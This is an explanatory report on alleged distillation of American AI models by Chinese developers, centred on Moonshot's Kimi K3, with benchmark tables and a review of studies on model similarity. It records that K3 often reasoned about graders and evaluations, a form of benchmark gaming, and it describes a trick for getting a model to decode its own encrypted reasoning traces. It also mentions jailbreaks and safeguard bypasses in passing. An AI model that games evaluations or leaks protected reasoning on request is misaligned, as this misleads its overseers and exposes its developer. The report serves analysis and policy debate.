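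The data was cheap too. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, Claude's answers in the Alibaba campaign would have cost between $430,000 and $4.3 million, excluding the charge for the prompts. Resellers in China offer access at 70 to 90% below official prices, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). At those discounts, the answers could have cost between $43,000 and $1.3 million.

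The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.6 million, a figure that had attracted wide attention because American developers were spending far more. They called it misleading because it left out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. On the assumptions above, the answers DeepSeek took from Claude would have cost at most about $22,500, so including them would hardly change the total. The objection makes more sense if the agencies meant what American companies had spent on building the models that DeepSeek distilled. The figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself had said.

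The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' development, but this arithmetic does not establish that. The gain from such data also depends on the base model and how well the developer uses the data. Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US government to sanction the companies, concede that the size of the gain is "unclear and disputed".

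### What Chinese documents record

The evidence so far comes from the accusers. Reuters instead reviewed what Chinese developers had written themselves, along with other records, in more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carried the results on 17 November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The reporters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then use the answer in training repeatedly.

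Some researchers had described their methods openly. One paper, apparently the Shanghai group's study of o1, used 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate teams of AI agents.

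These papers are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, because the people who did the work wrote them. They are much weaker evidence for the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies described, because the projects were small and used OpenAI's models rather than Claude. GPT-4o was also nearly two years old by the time of the Meituan paper. Researchers who publish a method under their own names presumably don't regard it as theft, even though OpenAI's terms restrict it.

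The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none that instructed companies to distil American models. This fits the agencies' wording about awareness.

Some of the material may come from other people's conversations rather than the AI companies' own queries. Uren describes a large grey market through which students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for American models, and says some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. These customers may not know their conversations are being sold, unlike the users whose conversations trained Vicuna, who had chosen to post them. A company that buys such records can distil Claude without prompting it, and Anthropic would have trouble identifying the original conversations because they were ordinary use.

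### The replies and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have said very little in the press accounts of these cases. Eastland reports that Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, and The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence does not show whether the accusations are true, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to stay quiet either way.

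The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, Lyngaas reports, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to the country's own strength in science and technology.

The fullest answer came from China's Ministry of Commerce, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model released in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that Chinese models sometimes appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. A short interval limits how much a follower can take from the newest model, but it doesn't rule out distilling earlier models, or distilling the newest one very quickly, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of trying to do.

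The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none of them. The ministry thus dismissed the accusation of distillation as a smear while defending distillation as common practice, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended the technique as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

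Critics outside China accused the American developers of hypocrisy too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. It covered about 500,000 works at around $3,000 each. CyberScoop reports that American AI companies face similar lawsuits from artists and media organisations.

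The comparison is fair as far as permission goes. American developers trained on a great deal of writing without its authors' permission, and they now object when others train on their models' outputs without asking. The alleged campaigns also involved false accounts and evasion of a ban on use in China, unlike most training on public web pages. Hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. It matters more to what rules should apply, because a rule that protected Claude's outputs but not the books Claude learned from would be hard to justify to those books' writers.

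## Kimi K3 and the dispute over how much distillation contributes

The query records that American developers describe may show what followers took, but not how much it helped them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is the best case for studying this. It brought open models closer to the leading closed ones than they had been since 2024, and the White House and OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, as Anthropic had in February. Moonshot published the model's weights and a technical report, so outsiders can compare the accusations with the model.

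### Just behind the leaders

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion in Moonshot's earlier K2 models. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because much of the network consists of 896 sub-networks called experts, and only 16 of these are used at a time.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The table compares K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then the best models Anthropic and OpenAI offered to the public, and with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3.

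| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (nine tests of economically useful work) | 57 | 60 | 59 | 51 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (head-to-head comparisons of professional work) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,743 | – |
| Cost per task on the Intelligence Index | $0.95 | $2.75 | $1.04 | $0.47 |

The scores in the second row are Elo ratings, like those used in chess. On the usual scale, Fable 5's lead of 92 points means it would win about 63% of its comparisons with K3. K3 cost nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that this contrasted sharply with R1, which had sold as a cheap substitute.

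K3 also immediately ranked first on a leaderboard where developers choose the better of two web pages. Similar tests made the ChatGPT imitators of 2023 look better than they were, though a web page is easier to judge than a factual answer. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks K3's benchmark scores modestly overstate how useful it is, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort.

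LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, read K3's reasoning in 2,544 test runs for *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also spent a lot of time guessing what the grader would reward, even when there was no grader. This is another reason for caution, because a model with this habit may do better on tests than in ordinary work.

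### The accusations

Within a week of the launch, US officials accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the charge political or reckless and said the officials had given no evidence for it. Some also argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which may matter in court but has no bearing on how K3 became so good.

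Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Both accusations could be true, but they are competing explanations for Kimi K3's performance, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less it needed to copy.

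OpenAI was more cautious at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that same week that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 30 September blog post in which the company did accuse Moonshot. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces but sends them to some customers in encrypted form, so that a model can resume its earlier reasoning in a later request. The operators copied this encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text.

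OpenAI noticed a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security.

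Even 16,000 prompts could be valuable if they yielded full traces, since Li and colleagues had taught a model to reason with about as many. But most of the activity came too late to help K3. Only the early, low-level part came before Moonshot put K3 on sale, and the peak came more than a week after. If OpenAI is right about who was responsible, the traces are more likely to have helped a later model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

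### Fifteen days

Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded sarcastically to the White House. He wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Other accounts say K3 was released on 16 July.

The true interval was longer, because people had been able to use Fable for some time before 1 July, though probably not for long. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that the US government had temporarily put export controls on Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Vector Engineering Lab, in *Claude Fable*, a newsletter from about mid-June, already expected Fable to "return in the following weeks".

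Moonshot would not have needed to train the whole model after Fable came out, because distillation usually happens late in training and can be quick, as it was for the much smaller s1. But Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thinks that Fable, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3. He argues in *How distillation is used today* that after training a model on a teacher's answers, a developer still faces a long process of generating and filtering more data and doing a great deal of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz thinks that much of the distillation was probably from Fable, but he relies mainly on K3's behaviour and Moonshot's incentives.

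Lambert has the stronger argument about Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot distilled older Claude models, which had been available for months.

### What Moonshot could not have copied from answers

Distillation can't explain K3's design, because a model's answers don't reveal how its network works. Moonshot had published two of the main design changes before the launch.

In an ordinary language model, a mechanism called attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Three quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a fixed-size memory and selectively overwrite parts of it as they process the text. In an experimental model from 2025, this method cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast on inputs of a million tokens.

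The other change affects how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its result to a running total, which dilutes the contributions of early layers. K3's layers can instead draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature needed 20% less training computation to match an ordinary one.

Moonshot says that these changes, together with more experts and better training data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Nobody else has measured the gain, and "better data" could include another model's answers. But Moonshot released a good deal of the engineering code behind the model. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, lists six collections of it, including the system used to train K3 on agentic tasks through reinforcement learning. A company that relied wholly on copied answers would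 have had little use for such a system.

### When a model calls itself Claude

The most popular evidence against Moonshot is that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that on 17 July, K3 answered "Claude" in 4 of 10 runs when asked who it was with no other instructions. By 20 July the rate had dropped to 0 of 40, probably because Moonshot had corrected the behaviour. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could also produce the dated labels that programs use to call particular Claude models, although Claude doesn't use these labels for itself. Most of the false names in his tests came from one phrasing of the question.

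Many models occasionally get their own names wrong. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports the results of asking 190 models short questions about their identity in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. This is little evidence that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, because Chinese text about AI mentions DeepSeek a lot and a model can pick up the name from there.

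An experiment in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests how this happens. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models, removed any answers that mentioned an AI model or company, and trained other models on the rest. OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on answers by people and 52.8% after training on answers by Claude Sonnet 4.

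No answer in the training data contained the name Claude. The base model had apparently learned from the web to associate a certain style with Claude, so when it began to write in that style, it also called itself Claude. To check this, the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in caveman-style broken English and trained three models on them. The effect almost disappeared in two models and fell by about half in the third. The experiment was small, with one training run for each combination of model and teacher.

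If a thousand mundane answers can make a model call itself Claude, the name doesn't show whether Moonshot used a thousand answers or several million. It also doesn't show that Moonshot collected them itself, since Claude's answers are all over the web. A developer can train the name away in days, so a model that identifies itself correctly may have learned just as much from a rival.

Consistency in the wrong name a model gives itself is somewhat better evidence. When three earlier Kimi models gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time, so Claude's text, or text very like it, was likely a substantial part of their training data.

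In some respects, however, K3 writes more like OpenAI's models than like Claude. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, while K3 did so in 11%. K3 used dashes in 95% of its responses to those questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet never used them. Greenblatt also found K3's hidden reasoning closer in style to OpenAI's models than to Claude. K3 may have had several teachers, or Moonshot's later training may have masked the style of its main teacher.

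### What the weak spots suggest

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much wider gap than the general benchmarks do:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
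| ExploitBench: score for turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which supplies some of these figures, offers distillation as one explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so answers collected from Claude would include few on that subject. A model trained on those answers would be good at ordinary programming and poor at cyberattacks. The two institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

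Other results count against this explanation. Fable also refused most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, but Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on it. K3 is also weak in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), and Claude does not refuse to do mathematics. A simpler explanation for both weaknesses is that Moonshot had less computing power and used it for the skills that customers pay for.

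Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, soon overcame the weakness in cyberattacks. By the end of September Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, at hacking (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling Claude too. If filters on Claude had caused the earlier weakness, Z.AI either got past them or used another source to train these skills.

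### How large a share

US officials and American AI companies have long attributed China's rapid progress mainly to distillation, and the agencies took a similar view in their September advisory. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, credits research. She said early in 2026 that the company could not afford simply to add computing power and so had to concentrate on "fundamental research and efficiency". Both sides have an obvious interest in their own explanation. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3*, reports that Chinese officials held K3 up as proof of home-grown innovation, while some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced.

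Lambert bases his estimate on published research rather than on knowledge of Moonshot. He thinks distillation matters most early in post-training, when a developer shows the model roughly a million good answers, preferably with their reasoning traces. It is particularly useful when a developer enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics. But reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a model's final performance than it used to, so he concludes distillation's share is falling.

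He doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. He argues that they could not afford to do so on a large scale and that the benefit would be small. He adds that two leading open projects have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teacher models.

Distillation's share of a model's improvement is hard to define because the stages of training depend on one another. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems at first, 40% after distillation alone, 30% after reinforcement learning alone and 70% after both (invented numbers). Distillation accounts for 20 of the 50 points gained if it is counted first, and 40 if it is counted last. R1-Zero learned nothing from questions it always got wrong, so a few copied answers in a new field could make a lot of later reinforcement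 learning possible. Much of the gain may therefore depend on copying, as officials claim, even if most of it comes during reinforcement learning, as Lambert claims.

Greenblatt judged that K3's base model was about eight months behind Anthropic's, based on how well K3 does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Mowshowitz's median guess for the finished model was six months. If both are right, Moonshot made up about two months in later training, through distillation and everything else it did at that stage. However, that figure is rough because both estimates are informal, and some of Claude's text may also have gone into the base model.

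Mowshowitz also notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 was far larger than its predecessors, which he thinks explains many of its gains. Both points make it unlikely that distilling Fable caused a sudden jump, though years of distillation may have contributed to the trend itself.

### Measuring the lag

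Researchers usually measure a lag by counting the months between the leader's first release to reach a given score and the follower's release with that score. Epoch AI, a research group, did this in January 2026 with its Capabilities Index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average.

AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyberattack tasks shortly before K3 came out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 465* (2026) that the gap between them had shrunk that year. In October Epoch AI published its own comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

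| Estimate | Follower | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January | Chinese models | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| AISI, July | Open-weight models before K3 | Cyberattack tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Brockman, July | Chinese models | Personal estimate | About 4 months |
| Mowshowitz, July | Kimi K3 | Unofficial score on Epoch AI's index | 6 months |
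| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |

The rows measure different things, so they do not show a steady fall from seven months to three. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until a follower releases a model, then drops at once. Raschka measured it for the best open model at the time.

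The public lag between leaders and followers depends as much on when leaders release their models as on how much followers progress. Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April but let only selected organisations use it. Fable, which it built on Mythos, returned to general sale on 1 July after the temporary export controls. K3 came out two weeks later, but more than three months after the preview of Mythos, which was still better than K3. When a leader or its government holds a model back, the public lag shrinks even if no follower has improved.

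The cause of a lag cannot be determined from its length alone. A follower might take four months because it spent them collecting a rival's answers, or because it had the same idea and bought its chips later. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that Alibaba says trails only Fable 5. Alibaba could not have trained a model of that size on K3's answers in three days. The two companies were probably developing similar models at the same time, perhaps sharing some knowledge, since Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot.

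A better test would be to train the same base model with and without a rival's answers, as DeepSeek did when it compared distillation with reinforcement learning. Only Moonshot has the data to do this for K3. Another test would be to see whether followers fall behind after leaders block their access, provided that nothing else changes at the same time.

### American products built on Kimi

Copying also goes from China to the United States. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, an AI model for programmers. cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* recounts how a developer debugging a program noticed that Cursor's system gave the model's name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" presumably stands for the reinforcement learning that Cursor had added. Moonshot then said publicly that its Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2, as Willison recorded.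 This is much firmer evidence of copying than anyone has published about K3, because it comes from Cursor's own product and Moonshot confirmed it.

It differs from the alleged campaigns against Claude because Moonshot had put K2.5's weights online for others to build on. Under the licence for the K2 models, a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product. K3's licence is stricter and requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Willison. As its models have improved, Moonshot has become less willing to let others profit from them freely.

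Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, another American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, which came out the day before K3. China's Ministry of Commerce had named no one when it said that American companies distil Chinese models, but this is a clear example. It was legitimate because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly. K2.5 was one of the Kimi models that kept calling themselves Claude. If K2.5 did learn from Claude, some of what it learned may have reached Inkling, even if Thinking Machines never queried Claude.

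## Whether copying makes models more alike

If habits can pass from Claude to Kimi K2.5 and on to Inkling, copying across the industry should make models more alike. Several groups have measured how alike models are, but finding out why they are alike is much harder.

### Wrong names and similar answers

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation. In one test, they asked eight models questions such as which company had developed them. They hid the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training, and used a program to repeatedly reword the jailbreaks that worked. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max claimed to be another developer's model in about a quarter of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, almost never did.

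In the other test, a judge model scored each model's answers from 1 to 5 on how similar they were to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in style, logic and content.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 3.63 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3.88 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 3.90 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu, now Z.AI) | 4.05 |
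| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 4.14 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 4.17 |
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models are highly distilled, except Claude, Doubao and Gemini, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their two tests, one of whether a model claims to be another company's and one of how closely its writing resembles GPT-4o's, gave conflicting results for Qwen2.5-72B. It never claimed to be another company's model, but it wrote more like GPT-4o than DeepSeek-V3 did. Phi-4 usually named Microsoft as its developer, even though Microsoft deliberately trained it on GPT outputs. Base models gave wrong names far more often than finished ones. For the smallest Qwen2.5 tested, the rates were 21% and 0.1%. Lee and colleagues inferred that base models are more distilled, but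 base models have had no training about their own identity and have been trained on a lot of web text about ChatGPT, which could also explain the wrong names.

Developers can also remove the wrong names, as Moonshot apparently did when K3 called itself Claude. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put indirect questions to 16 newer models. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 61% of conversations and K2.6 in 11%. The rate for Alibaba's models fell from 74% with Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% with Qwen3.6-Plus. Neither company is likely to have rebuilt its model without a rival's data between two such close versions.

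The similarity score may be a fair measure of likeness, but it is a poor guide to who copied whom, judging by cases where the teacher is known. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models, and these scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for similarity to R1 on mathematics problems. R1 scored 4.7 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's finished o1 (4.5), although R1 probably didn't get its reasoning from o1.

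### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Researchers therefore look at what happens when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
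|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models can choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice would predict without copying each other, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People fall for the same ones too. If the official answer to a question is itself wrong, good models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

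On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed about 7 points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models there that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average ones.

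Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 stood out by giving the same answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. Agreement this close is hard to explain by similar training alone, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

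$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the score is 0.42. Zero means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

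Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that distillation within one company would not distort the result. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Distillation between companies could still have affected the comparison, so copying may explain part of the trend or none of it.

Their brief look at the causes does not settle whether copying is responsible. The trend was stronger in models with instruction training, the stage at which developers most often use answers from a rival's model. But developers also use similar methods and public datasets at that stage, which could explain the trend too.

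### Open-ended questions

Multiple-choice tests leave little room for variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

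The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data or contamination with other models' text as possible causes, but did not test either.

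Some of this likeness comes from how it was measured. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to different requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, in response to the same request. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

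Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs did, so Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of the effect is real. But the 61% came from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether different companies' models are alike.

The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues checked and in 81% of answers from 15 newer models, while weaving appeared in 3% and 14%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare models with people and found the models' creative answers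 much more alike.

### Tracing a model to its teacher

Similarity alone often identifies the wrong teacher, the model whose answers another model was trained on. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained 19 small models, each on answers from one of three teachers, then tried to identify the teacher from a list of four, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Comparing answers by meaning identified the teacher for every model trained on a Llama model's answers, but for none trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

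They had much more success when they also used an earlier version of the student. They measured the probability each version assigned to each candidate teacher's answers, and chose the teacher whose answers had risen most in probability. For example, suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −1.2 to −0.8 for teacher A's answers and from −0.6 to −0.5 for teacher B's (invented numbers). The student still assigns a higher probability to B's answers, perhaps because they are simpler, but A's rose by 0.4 and B's by only 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. When Rawat and colleagues applied it to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match among the candidates.

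The method needs access to the models' probabilities and a suitable earlier version. Rawat and colleagues tested it mainly on students with a single teacher. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, used only the text of models' answers to identify which teacher model a student had been trained on. They replaced each word with its part of speech, counted short sequences such as adjective-noun-verb, and checked whether the student's patterns were unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. They tested this on twelve public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen models trained on R1's answers. Ten of the twelve had received further training without any more of R1's answers.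 The method traced all twelve to R1, and correctly did not trace the two original Qwen models to it.

R1's sentence patterns had therefore survived later training by other developers. But Jang and colleagues found that training on new examples can hide an earlier teacher, so a negative result does not rule out copying. Identifying the teacher also became much less reliable when the candidates included models closely related to it.

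Other researchers try to reconstruct whole family trees of models, as in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). *TokenPrint* (2026) maps the similarity of many models at once, including models that share no weights. It presents the map as a source of hypotheses about ancestry, to be tested by other means. This caution is sensible because unrelated models can become similar and one model may have several teachers.

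### Other causes of likeness

Even without distillation, models would have much in common, because their developers train on overlapping web text, use similar methods and try to do well on the same benchmarks. Web text now contains many chatbot answers, as DeepSeek found, so training on it is not fully distinct from distillation.

None of the large similarity studies separates these causes from distillation. The experiments on tracing teachers come closer because the researchers controlled what the students learned from. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, students built on Google, Meta and Alibaba models picked up their teacher's sentence patterns. This is good evidence that distillation makes models write more alike, but the researchers did not check whether students of the same teacher also made the same mistakes.

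*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a small study, found no effect of distillation on an internal pattern that many small models share and that is related to how they represent true statements. If the models shared this pattern because of common ancestry, those trained without distillation should have fitted it less well. But two such models, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama, ranked seventh and fifth of fourteen, ahead of two Llama models that Meta had distilled from larger ones. Models can apparently develop at least this similarity without copying.

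Researchers could test this more directly by training base models from several companies with and without answers from the same teacher, then comparing their mistakes. Until someone does this on a large scale, no one will know how much of the similarity between models comes from copying. Distillation clearly spreads style and probably spreads some errors, but the rise in shared mistakes among more accurate models could have happened without it.

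### When systems fail together

Models that are alike, for whatever reason, are less useful as backups for one another. Suppose a hospital checks every prescription with three AI systems, each of which misses 5% of dangerous errors. If their failures are independent, all three will miss about one dangerous error in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), but if the systems are identical, all three will miss one in 20.

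Even partial similarity removes most of the protection. If each system catches 95% of dangerous errors, but a shared flaw makes all three miss the same 2% and their other failures are independent, they fail together about 160 times as often as fully independent systems would. A hospital that buys from three companies may not know that all three trained their systems on the same rival's answers.

Farmers face the same problem when they all plant one crop variety, since a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that widespread use of the same algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire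 in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list still available.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the many others are equally ordinary. A firm's recruiters put her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. If nobody puts her first, nobody hires her. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her:

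| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

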